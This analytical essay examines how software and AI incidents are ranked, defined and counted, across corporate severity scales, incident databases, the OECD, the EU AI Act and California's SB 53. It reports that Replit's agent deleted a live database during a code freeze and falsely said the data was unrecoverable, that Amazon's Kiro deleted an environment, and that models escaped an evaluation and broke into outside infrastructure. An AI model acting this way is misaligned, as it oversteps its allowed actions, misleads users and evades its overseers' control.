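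Grafana Labs' *Why you should embrace more incidents (seriously!)* (2025) describes the same temptation. Someone who wants a promotion and has a target for the most severe incidents may lower an incident's rank, or handle it in private channels where management won't see it. Money can also depend directly on the rank. According to Adaptive Capacity Labs, some contracts give customers refunds only for incidents above a certain level. De Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, warn in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* (2025) that judging reliability by raw incident counts creates "perverse incentives".

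Staff can also meet a percentage target by reclassifying incidents. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a goal of bringing more than 80% of S1 and S2 incidents under control within 30 minutes. If a company with this goal has ten such incidents in a month and controls seven in time, it scores 70% and misses. If staff then reclassify two of the slow ones as S3, the score becomes seven out of eight, or 87.5%, and the company passes without having fixed anything faster. GitLab has a partial defence against this, since its ranks are supposed to reflect an incident's greatest impact and stay the same after the repair. But staff can also adjust a rank as they learn more, and a table of final ranks doesn't show whether they did so to correct a mistake or to meet the target.

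People also have reasons to rank incidents too high. Adaptive Capacity Labs notes that severe incidents help engineering managers get hiring money they couldn't get otherwise. PagerDuty tells staff to pick the higher level when in doubt. At GitLab, customers can declare an emergency, which the company publicly defines as their installation being down or completely unusable. Yet GitLab's *Document criteria for potential exceptions to our definition of emergency* says that support staff rarely downgrade emergencies, even though many don't meet the definition.

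All of this is testimony from people who work on incidents, none of whom measured how many ranks were wrong. It is good evidence that the pressures exist but poor evidence of their size. The overall bias probably differs between companies. Ranks are likely to be too low where a bonus depends on having few SEV-1s, and too high where nobody counts high ranks and assigning one is the quickest way to get help.

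### What published incident reports can show

If severity labels measured harm well, one might expect longer outages to have more severe labels. The best-known test of this comes from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public reports of software failures. It had about 1,800 reports from close to 600 organisations when InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* described its 2021 findings. A year later it had almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations (Nash, 2022, *Rethinking Reliability*), and the total later passed 10,000 (The VOID, 2024).

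Courtney Nash, who started the collection, accepts incident reports ranging from a tweet or status-page notice to a detailed review. Her team records only what a report states and leaves a field blank rather than guess. In about 7,000 incidents with both a duration and a severity label, Nash found no correlation between the two, apart from tiny effects at two companies. One of the longest events in her talk lasted 116 hours at the video company Wistia, where staff were updating some logs and weren't very worried.

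This result is a good reason not to use duration as a stand-in for severity. It is weaker evidence about harm, because duration and severity are both measured poorly. Nash calls duration "grey data" because companies decide for themselves when an incident began and ended. The severity labels mostly come from status pages, where they may mean something quite different from an internal SEV level. Statuspage, Atlassian's tool for publishing such pages, calculates a label from the state the company has set for each component of its service. Atlassian's *Top-level status and incident impact calculations* explains how staff can override that label by hand.

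Selection may also have weakened the correlation. Atlassian uses its status page for developers to report major incidents (Sev 1 and Sev 2), and an incident manager decides whether and when to update it. If other companies do likewise, the data largely omit short, trivial incidents, which would have contributed most to a correlation. With 7,000 incidents, even a modest relationship should be visible, so random noise alone is unlikely to be hiding a strong one. More plausibly, either duration or the public severity label is a poor indicator of harm, but the VOID data can't show which.

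Severity labels are also hard to check against the incident reports. *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis* (Aldea, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined 1,268 VOID reports from 2022 to 2024 that had a text description. Most said little more than that a service had a problem and engineers had fixed it. Aldea found that such reports offer little basis for disputing the assigned severity, and dropped every report shorter than 750 characters, which left 348.

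The thesis also shows why the collection does not measure a failure rate. The collection lists 1,232 reports for 2022, 23 for 2023 and 13 for 2024. Software did not become 99% more reliable over those two years, so the drop must mean that the collection took in far fewer reports, whatever the reason.

Published reports are more useful for learning how failures happen. Aldea used a language model to classify the longer reports and, excluding planned maintenance, attributed 54% of the incidents to software changes. Of these, 13.6% were critical, compared with 7.9% of the others. The classification is rough, since one student checked it on 34 reports, but this pattern can suggest where to look for trouble, such as in agents that deploy code. It can't show how often deployments go wrong without a count of all deployments. Near misses are also scarce in the VOID. InfoQ gives three reasons from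 the 2021 report: they are harder to detect, they don't trigger the formal process, and publishing them can make a company look bad.

### The case for keeping the scale

Defenders of severity levels mostly care about speed. Atlassian argues that a team without them will spend the first crucial minutes of a major incident working out how important it is and who should handle it. Because early guesses can be wrong, PagerDuty forbids arguing about severity during an incident and tells responders to assume the worst, get on with the repair and review the level afterwards. This is sensible advice for an emergency, since if ten people join a call about a test database and only two are needed, the other eight can leave.

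Later review, when it happens, can also correct many early mistakes in severity ratings. GitLab requires reviews for S1 and S2 incidents but not for S3 and S4, so an incident first rated too high will be reviewed, while one rated too low may not be. If ratings are corrected only in review, the final count of severe incidents will be too low, even if the initial ratings were too high as often as they were too low.

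A stronger reply is to base severity levels on measurements instead of people's judgment. PagerDuty recommends defining them by the percentage of users or accounts affected. *Lessons learned in incident management* (Beyda and Delinger, 2021) describes how the file-storage company Dropbox went further. Its on-call engineers used to look up the severity level in a table that matched it to the drop in availability. This took minutes, and a couple of times nobody filed an incident at all. In 2020 Dropbox began filing availability incidents automatically whenever the measured drop was large enough, so engineers no longer had to remember to file them and could not bargain over them.

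But Dropbox also found that some steep drops in availability barely affected customers, while some drops that only just qualified as incidents made dropbox.com useless. The website had much less traffic than the desktop and mobile apps, so even a complete failure there hardly changed the overall availability figure. Dropbox responded by monitoring about 20 important web pages and components separately.

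An automatic rule like this would also miss the deleted test database, because almost every request to the service would still succeed. A company could add rules for deleted records or payments sent in error, but it would have to think of each kind of harm in advance.

### Types and complexity instead of ranks

Honeycomb replaced its severity levels with six types of incident. "Ambiguous" is the default for things that look bad but aren't fully broken. "Internal" covers tests and other events that don't affect customers. "Security" incidents have their own procedures. A "time bomb" is an internal problem that will get worse without a lot of work. An "isolated" incident affects one or a few customers, and a "major" one affects key features or important customers.

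The deleted database would probably be "isolated", although the words "important customers" could justify "major". Hebert accepts some vagueness because the incident type is meant to bring in the right people. A security incident, for example, automatically opens a private channel and invites the security team.

After a year Honeycomb was still using the types, and most of the engineers it polled had found them useful. Most incidents were "ambiguous", as Hebert had expected. The biggest complaint was that the company's software didn't allow anyone to change the type once an incident had started. Because this is one company's report on its own experiment, with no comparison group, it shows that types are workable but not that they work better than ranks. Types would probably be worse for counting harm, because little can be learned about what customers suffered from a record in which most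 incidents are labeled "ambiguous" and keep that label after the facts become clear. Dropbox gives each incident both a level and a type, such as "security" or "availability", which at least distinguishes lost data from slow pages.

Another option is to record how complicated an incident was to handle. Nash recommends tracking the "cost of coordination", an idea from Laura Maguire's doctoral research. It includes the number of people and teams involved, the tools and chat channels they used, and whether public relations staff had to help. A company can count these without much argument, and they show how much strain incidents put on its staff.

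Severity levels don't track harm to customers very well. Adaptive Capacity Labs points out that a sev 1 can have a straightforward fix, while a sev 4 can puzzle the best engineers for a long time. If an agent wipes the only copy of a customer's data and one engineer establishes within five minutes that it can't be recovered, the response takes almost no coordination.

### When companies count the labels

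A slightly wrong severity level does little damage when it is used only to decide who joins a call. Errors matter more when the labels are added up, because any bias in them carries into the total. The rules for combining incidents can also distort the total. At GitLab, if a minor fault recurs and requires weekend work, staff should merge the separate S3 or S4 incidents into a single S2. An agent that breaks the same tool on three Saturdays could therefore be recorded as causing either three minor incidents or one serious one.

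Comparisons between companies are especially unreliable. Dropbox numbers its levels from 0 to 3, so its SEV-1 is only the second-worst. Readers can't usefully compare Amazon's high-severity incidents of March 2026 with another company's without knowing both definitions, and neither definition has to match a legal threshold for reporting. Labels may not be comparable even within one company. GitLab's *Align infradev severity matrix definition to include Dedicated* proposes a shared definition for the main GitLab website and GitLab Dedicated, which gives each customer a separate installation, because the two products had used different thresholds for ranking bugs.

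Changing a severity scheme can also create an apparent trend. GitLab's *Align severities of incidents and infradev to business impact for escalated customers* proposed new grounds for a high rank that apply "regardless of customer impact". An update to the Dedicated installations that was blocked for more than a week would become an S2, and so would a problem that might drive away an unhappy Dedicated customer, even if that customer saw nothing wrong with the product. These are good reasons for GitLab to act quickly, but they can distort incident counts. If a company that adopts such a rule normally has twelve S2 incidents a quarter, plus four blocked updates that it used to rank as S3, it will now report sixteen S2s, an increase of a third, with the same number of failures. An analyst who has only the labels would see a real increase in severe incidents. If the company has also recorded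 how many customers each incident affected and what they lost, the analyst can apply the new rule to the old incidents and see that nothing has changed.

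## Incident, near miss and serious incident in databases and law

Companies write severity levels for their own use, but public incident databases and reporting laws need definitions that work across thousands of companies. These definitions differ on whether an event must harm someone to count, and how severely. Suppose a technician cuts off an agent's access just before it deletes a hospital's records. One major database would classify this as an incident and another as a "hazard", while the European Union's AI Act would not require anyone to report it.

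### Alleged harm and near harm

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident in the AI Incident Database as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The database's current definition, in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), specifies harm "to people, property, or the environment". The guide also explains how editors should apply each term.

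"Alleged" means that editors record what public sources claim without having to establish the facts, so an event can enter the database even if the company involved denies it. "Implicated" means that the AI played an important part, though not necessarily the main one. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. "Event" excludes general risks. For example, McGregor and colleagues don't count an article about altered street signs that fool image-recognition software as an incident, because nobody has yet exploited the weakness.

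"Near harm" is the database's term for a near miss. The guide limits it to events that were on course to cause harm until something outside the system stopped them. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard stopped it.

The database also has a second tier, "issues", for alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected". McGregor and colleagues proposed it because reports that didn't qualify as incidents were accumulating. For example, they had at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, but were waiting for a known misidentification before recording an incident.

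The AI Incident Database introduced "variants" for systems that fail repeatedly in the same way. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harm. If an agent wrongly deletes files belonging to 500 customers, one after another, editors can record one incident with 499 variants. They can also create new incidents if grouping the events would hide important differences. The incident count could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 500.

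The guide sets a low bar for severity. A court filing that lawyers later corrected can qualify, as can an unjustified account suspension. But the consequence has to matter "beyond the bare fact of malfunction", which excludes user annoyance and ordinary downtime.

### Actual, potential and serious harm

The OECD separates actual harm from potential harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. In an AI hazard, the system's development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to" such harm, and this category includes near misses. A serious incident causes a more severe form of one of the four harms.

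The EU's AI Act has only the serious kind. Under Article 3(49), quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. They closely resemble the OECD's:

| Harm to | OECD incident | OECD serious incident | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | "injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people" | Death, or "serious harm" to health | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" |
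| Critical infrastructure | "disruption of the management and operation" | "serious and irreversible disruption" | "serious and irreversible disruption" |
| Rights | "violations of human rights", or breach of laws protecting "fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights" | A "serious violation" or "serious breach" | "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" |
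| Property and surroundings | "harm to property, communities or the environment" | "serious harm" to the same | "serious harm to property or the environment" |

The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. If an agent shuts down a regional power grid for two days and engineers then restore it completely, the disruption is serious but arguably reversible. The blackout would then count as a serious incident only if it met another part of the definition, for instance because somebody died.

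The EU threshold in the rights row is oddly low by comparison. The OECD requires a serious violation, but the EU text does not. Under a literal reading of the EU text, a hiring agent that discriminates against one applicant causes a serious incident, while an agent that destroys €5,000 worth of data may not.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" covers events in which a person acts between the AI and the harm. In an example the law firm Jones Walker gives, based on the European Commission's draft guidance, an AI system's wrong medical analysis leads a doctor to make a decision that injures the patient.

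The EU definition is less clear about financial losses. It doesn't mention them or damage to an organisation's reputation, both of which Perset and Aranda count as harm to property. But in its draft guidance the European Commission (2025) aims to align with the OECD "wherever possible", so large financial losses probably qualify.

The OECD uses language models to apply these definitions to incidents it collects from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the models first label an event from a summary and then label each news article about it. If the article labels disagree with the event's label, the event takes the most common article label. A real deletion could therefore be labeled a hazard if two of three articles described it mainly as a warning of worse to come.

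California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most capable AI models, sets a much higher bar for its "critical safety incident". Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe its main thresholds in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if death, injury or property damage follows. Catastrophic harm requires "a single incident" that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth over $1 billion. Loss of control of a model counts if it kills or injures someone. The only trigger that needs no confirmed harm is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

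### Which duties apply in December 2026

Europe's main reporting duty, Article 73 of the EU AI Act, is formally in force but probably binds almost nobody yet. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone died, and two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first.

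Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the reporting duty it places on providers depends on a classification that doesn't apply yet. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk without changing the date of Article 73. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Even after these dates, the Act will cover most older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly. Many agents will stay outside Article 73 because ordinary coding and customer service are not among the listed uses.

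Under a separate duty in Article 55, the largest AI developers, those providing general-purpose models with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, shows that this part of the Act has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

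This duty was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office what had happened. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies. The Act's coverage may be unclear partly because Article 55 applies to makers of models, while the definition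 of a serious incident refers to an AI system. A model being tested in a laboratory may not be part of any system the company has put on the market.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, but with thresholds this high it will rarely produce a report about an agent.

### Four cases under four definitions

The best-known case of a destructive coding agent involves Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-English instructions. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app and had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing in the live system may change. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin did get the data back. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced a stricter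 separation between test and live databases.

The table applies the four definitions to this event and three hypothetical ones. It does not cover who has a legal duty to report.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU serious incident | SB 53 critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | Incident | Incident, probably not serious | Probably not | No |
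| An agent disables a minor internal tool for 13 hours | Out of scope | Incident, if lost staff time is a harm | No | No |
| Something blocks an agent's destructive command before it runs | Incident (near harm) if the block came from outside the system, otherwise usually not | Hazard | No | No, unless the model was deceiving its developer to subvert controls |
| An agent pays 10,000 wrong refunds of $1 each | One incident, if a source documents the loss | One incident or 10,000 | Probably not | No |

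The Replit deletion easily meets the AI Incident Database's definition, because a real user lost live data, at least for a while, and this would not have happened without the agent. It is also an OECD incident if data counts as property, since an ordinary incident has no minimum size. Under EU law it could qualify only as serious harm to property, and the case for that is weak if the owner soon recovers the data. Permanent loss would make the case much stronger, so the classification depends partly on whether there was a working backup. SB 53 clearly does not apply, because the agent's false statement about recovery misled a user but was not an attempt to subvert the developer's controls.

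Atherton and McGregor exclude service outages unless they have a documented serious effect, such as interrupted emergency care or a material financial loss. They also tell editors not to treat scale as a substitute for harm, so thousands of complaints about an outage would not be enough to include it. The OECD's definition has no such exclusion. If an internal tool fails and forty engineers can't work for a day, their employer loses money, and financial loss is harm to property. The OECD's monitor lists Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption, which suggests a fairly low threshold for inclusion in practice.

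How to classify a blocked command depends on where the AI system ends. The AI Incident Database's guide defines an AI system broadly enough to include its tools, workflows and human operators. A colleague who happens to see the command and stops the agent is clearly outside the system, while a permission setting that rejects the command looks like a built-in safeguard. But many agents ask a person to approve risky commands, and an engineer who clicks "reject" could be either an outside intervention or a safeguard working as designed. Two careful editors could disagree, and their counts would be very different at a company where agents request approval hundreds of times a day. The OECD avoids this problem by classifying a near miss as a hazard regardless of who or what stopped it.

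The company has lost $10,000 through 10,000 wrong refunds. Editors of the AI Incident Database would regard one wrong refund as ordinary friction, but they can treat a traceable series as one event. The OECD's phrase "series of events" also allows this grouping but doesn't require it, so an analyst who reads the definition literally could record 10,000 incidents. The loss is probably not serious harm to property under EU law unless the company is tiny, and it is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

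The EU classification might be different if the agent had underpaid 10,000 customers in several countries. Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU laws that protect individuals' interests. This provision is the closest the Act comes to a rule for small harms that add up.

If one agent caused all four events in a year, it would have two incidents under the AI Incident Database's rules, or three if an outsider blocked the command. Under the OECD's rules, it would have one hazard and two or three incidents, or more than 10,000 incidents if each refund counts separately. It would probably have no incidents under either law.

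### Harm that accumulates or never stops

Gomez and colleagues argue that rules which assess one event at a time will systematically miss some harms. They designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases led to escalation, two led to a lesser alert, and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but harm that built up from many small events was harder to handle.

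In one case, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but that millions together reach 4 or 5. Their criteria group incidents with a common cause, which allowed the case to escalate. But they also report that the case didn't reach level 4 in any single category under the scale's own descriptions, so the escalation seems to rest on their judgment that the harm was severe. It's easy to agree with that judgment, but ten cases that the researchers chose and assessed themselves can't show how much harm current laws miss.

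The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets a precedent for adding small events together. It requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues list its thresholds, which include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, and losses above €100,000. The refund error's losses would be well below €100,000, but at a firm with 80,000 customers it would affect 12.5% of them and exceed the 10% threshold.

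Grouping doesn't help when there is no distinct event to group. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for low-level harm that continues across a large population without a clear beginning or end. An agent that makes small mistakes in thousands of companies' accounts every day would be one example. The example Gomez and colleagues give is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. They describe standing conditions as harm that is already happening, but the estimate doesn't establish that, because it includes people who would have psychosis anyway and doesn't measure how many of them a chatbot made worse.

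For such conditions they propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which a company would continuously measure how often a type of harm occurs and report when the rate rises abnormally or passes a set limit. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. The steps are to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set the tolerances. Agreement has to come first because companies that define harm differently will produce rates that can't be compared.

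Suppose the refund agent handles two million refunds a month and normally gets 2,000 wrong, a rate of 0.1%. The company has to report if the rate passes 0.2%. The 10,000 extra errors raise it to 0.6% and lead to one report, although no single refund would have justified one.

This example also shows why vague tolerances are a problem. If errors grow by 10% a month, the rate passes the 0.2% limit after eight months. But if the rule requires a report only when errors double from one month to the next, the company never has to report, even though errors have tripled after a year. A steady 2,000 errors a month would never trigger a report under either rule. Somebody has to decide that this level is acceptable, and Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed standards, developers will in effect decide for themselves. They also acknowledge that recorded AI incidents are too few to establish reliable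 baselines, and that developers hold most of the data that could help.

The reporting burden is a serious objection, and EU legislators justified the Digital Omnibus partly by a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Monitoring refunds adds little work because companies already record them. Monitoring psychological harm is much harder because it requires analysing users' private conversations and agreeing on what to look for.

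Tolerances should reduce the number of trivial reports, because one report about a rate can replace thousands about individual errors. McGregor and colleagues warned that human editors would quickly be overwhelmed if they had to process every discrete event. But tolerances can also produce many false alarms. If 5,000 companies each monitor 20 types of harm, and chance alone pushes 1% of the rates over their limits in a given month, regulators will receive 1,000 false alarms that month. Tolerance-based monitoring therefore looks most promising for frequent, well-defined errors such as wrong refunds, and much less promising for the psychological harms that Gomez and colleagues mainly had in mind.

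### Whether near misses should count

Near misses are worth recording mainly because companies can learn from them without waiting for harm. In one case described by Gomez and colleagues, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 out of 5 and the potential harm at 4 or 5. A criminal could have found the same weakness, and other companies can learn from it whether or not one did. Yet Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses, although international aviation rules require investigations of them.

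A near-miss category can also encourage companies to report events openly. McGregor and colleagues suggest that if countries punish companies for failing to disclose incidents, a lower tier would let a company report an event first, perhaps with a waiver of penalties, and settle its classification later.

Counts of near misses are much less reliable than counts of harm. When an agent deletes a database, the owner usually complains, but a blocked command appears only in a log that someone has to read. Suppose two companies each block 500 destructive commands from their agents, and one reviews every blocked command while the other checks 1% of them. The first will record 500 near misses and the second about five, so the more careful company will look 100 times worse.

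The count also depends on what reviewers can imagine. The OECD's definition of a hazard includes anything that "could plausibly lead to" harm, and an engineer who tries can think of a disaster that might follow from almost any wrong command. Atherton and McGregor limit this by requiring a documented chain of events with a real target, and they warn editors not to treat every blocked probe as near harm. Their rule makes the count steadier but excludes near misses that nobody wrote up.

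Combining near misses and actual harm in one count also hides the benefit of safeguards that turn harm into near misses. Suppose an agent deletes ten live databases in a year. The company adds a permission check, which blocks eight of the agent's ten attempts the next year. Harm falls by 80%, but the combined count is ten in both years. The AI Incident Database's rule would give two in the second year, because the check is a built-in safeguard. That is the right number for the company's customers, but it doesn't show that the agent is as prone to deleting databases as before. Another company that installs the same agent without the check should expect ten deletions a year.

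A company can avoid this by reporting the two deletions and the eight blocked attempts separately. Counts of blocked attempts are only worth comparing between companies if software logs every blocked command under the same rule, so that the counts don't depend on who was paying attention.

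## When a failure is attributed to the agent

A company that logs every event under the same rule still has to decide which events to attribute to the agent. By attributing more of them to other causes, it can lower the agent's measured failure rate without preventing any accidents.

People also mean different things by "AI caused it". The table below lists five ways a company could lose a customer database, and someone could blame AI for each.

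| Part played by AI | How the company loses the database |
|---|---|
| Agent action | An agent runs the command that deletes it |
| AI-written code | A clean-up script that an AI wrote last month deletes the wrong records |
| AI advice | An engineer asks an agent which databases are unused, gets a wrong answer and deletes a live one |
| Excess permissions | An agent that should only be able to read the database can also delete it, and does |
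| AI-prompted change | An AI finds a security flaw, and an engineer wipes the database while rushing to fix it |

The customer suffers the same harm in every row. Safety researchers will mostly care about agent actions, but a company deciding whether to buy an agent should also care about bad advice and bad code, because it will suffer from those too. The AI-prompted change is the most doubtful case, because a human researcher who found the same flaw could have set off the same rush, and few people would say that the researcher destroyed the database.

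Excess permissions do damage only when the agent uses them, so every failure they cause also involves an action by the agent. Amazon and its critics disagree about whether to attribute such failures to the permissions or to the agent.

### "User error, not AI error"

After Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated the environment behind a customer tool in December 2025, the company called the event user error, not AI error. Its argument goes roughly like this:

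1. The engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been, and Kiro worked with those permissions.
2. Any other developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage with them.
3. The cause was therefore the permissions and not the AI.

Amazon is right that the configuration was faulty, and nobody seems to dispute that the permissions were too broad. But this does not clearly make the event the *user's* error, because the engineer who ran Kiro may not have set those permissions.

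Another tool could have done the same damage, but a failure rate depends on how often damage happens, not just on whether it is possible. Suppose engineers with overly broad permissions delete a live environment once in 100,000 changes, and an agent with identical permissions does so once in 10,000. A company that replaced its engineers with the agent would have ten times as many deletions over the same number of changes. The permissions can't explain that difference because they are the same for both. "Any tool" is also somewhat too broad, because an ordinary deployment script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote it to do so, whereas Kiro selected that action itself.

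The conclusion also fails because an event can have several causes. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and it would not have done so if it had chosen a gentler way of making the changes. If narrower permissions would have prevented all of ten such deletions, and a careful engineer in the agent's place would have avoided nine, then the permissions account for 100% of the deletions and the agent for 90%. The shares add up to more than 100% because either remedy alone would have prevented nine of the deletions.

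Amazon's argument also applies to almost any accident, because an agent can only do what its permissions allow, and someone can always say afterward that the permissions should have been narrower. A company that used this argument consistently would never record an agent failure, however reckless its agent was.

Amazon still has a good case for fixing permissions. Narrower permissions protect against errors by agents, scripts and engineers, and a company can introduce them right away, while nobody knows how to build a model that never makes a bad choice. An engineering team that records the cause of an outage as "permissions" will probably prevent more outages than one that records it as "AI".

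Amazon also has a point that the use of AI in an accident may be a coincidence. If engineers use AI tools for most of their work, most of their accidents will happen while they are using AI, even if it contributes nothing to them. The company said it had no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. This is its most relevant claim because it is about frequency.

The strength of that claim depends on whether anyone checked it. A proper test would compare severe failures per change with and without AI tools, on the same systems and with the same permissions and reviews. Engineers may give agents the routine jobs, which would make agents look safer than they are, or the big rewrites, which would make them look more dangerous. The company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning changes that either an engineer or an agent could handle. The people who judge each failure should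 also not know whether AI tools were used.

Suppose ordinary changes cause a severe failure once in 10,000 and changes made with AI tools do so twice as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the test would need about 230,000 changes in each group, enough to produce around 70 severe failures in total. Amazon is one of the few companies that could plausibly run a test that large. Its two disputed events that winter are too few to show whether AI tools raise the rate of severe failures.

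### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

A few weeks after Amazon's statement, someone at the company appeared to have reached a different view. The occasion was a week in early March when four high-severity incidents hit the retail website. The Safety Mag put the lost orders at about 120,000 on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's explanation at the time was "a software code deployment", which fits almost every row of the table above.

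On 10 March Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, devoted a weekly meeting to the outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what the Financial Times found in two versions of a document for that meeting. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting.

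Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, it said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon described the meeting as routine and denied the Financial Times's report that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

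The draft and the reply don't strictly contradict each other. The draft described a pattern over several months and listed other factors, while the reply covered the incidents under discussion in March. "GenAI-assisted changes" is also a much wider category than "AI-written code". If an engineer asks an agent what to do and then types every line, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. The incident with the outdated wiki fits both the draft's description and the reply's.

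The deletion doesn't prove that Amazon hid something either, since it may have corrected a guess by the first author. But Treadwell also told staff, according to CNBC reporting that Roytburg cites, that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Executives don't usually slow down their engineers over a factor they consider irrelevant, so Amazon's management probably saw AI-assisted changes as a real risk, though it may not have measured that risk.

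By Amazon's account, one of the week's four incidents involved AI advice, and none involved agent actions or failures of AI-written code. The company also reported no excess permissions or AI-prompted changes. The number of AI incidents is therefore zero or one, depending on whether advice counts. If the draft's phrase applied to all four incidents, which nobody has shown, the number would be four.

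The incident with the bad advice would account for about 2% of the orders lost on 2 and 5 March combined if it happened on 2 March, and about 98% if it happened on 5 March.

The wiki case is also a good test of the user-error argument. Amazon could truthfully blame the engineer who made the change or whoever let the wiki go out of date. A careful person might have made the same mistake after reading the same page, but a person reading an old wiki can often see the date at the top or notice that a page mentions a system nobody uses any more. If the agent passed on its inference without such clues, it removed a chance to catch the error. A cause field that contains only "user error" would not record whether this happened, which would be useful to know.

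### The outages of November 2026

Amazon at least knew which tools its engineers had used, whereas in November 2026 the public had to judge a series of failures at unrelated organisations, most of which had published very little.

On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft 365 failed in 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time in 17 of the agency's 22 main control centres, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). On Monday the bank JPMorgan Chase had problems for hours. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, lost an internal network in the same period.

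That Monday evening Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI". The letters stand for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, Mullin was relying on a contact in the technology industry, whom he would not name, who theorized that programs which write and repair their own code could overwhelm older systems. In the same interview Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated". An anonymous contact's theory is very weak evidence about what failed at Chase.

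The better evidence concerns the two largest failures, and it suggests that AI did not cause them. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces its outage to a hidden defect in the version of Windows that its email servers used. Three conditions exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved traffic from Teams onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, the servers would have handled all three. Microsoft also said that AI agents were not involved in the outage. This doesn't rule out that an AI wrote the faulty code in July, but that is only speculation.

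The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris (2026), blamed the ground stop on an incompatibility between two types of router, which became worse after the company replaced a copper line with fibre. The routers then flooded the network with messages. But the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said a contractor accidentally caused the stop while trying to fix a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). An Associated Press story in PBS News' *Duffy expected to testify in Senate hearing* (2026) blames the bad installation of a new router.

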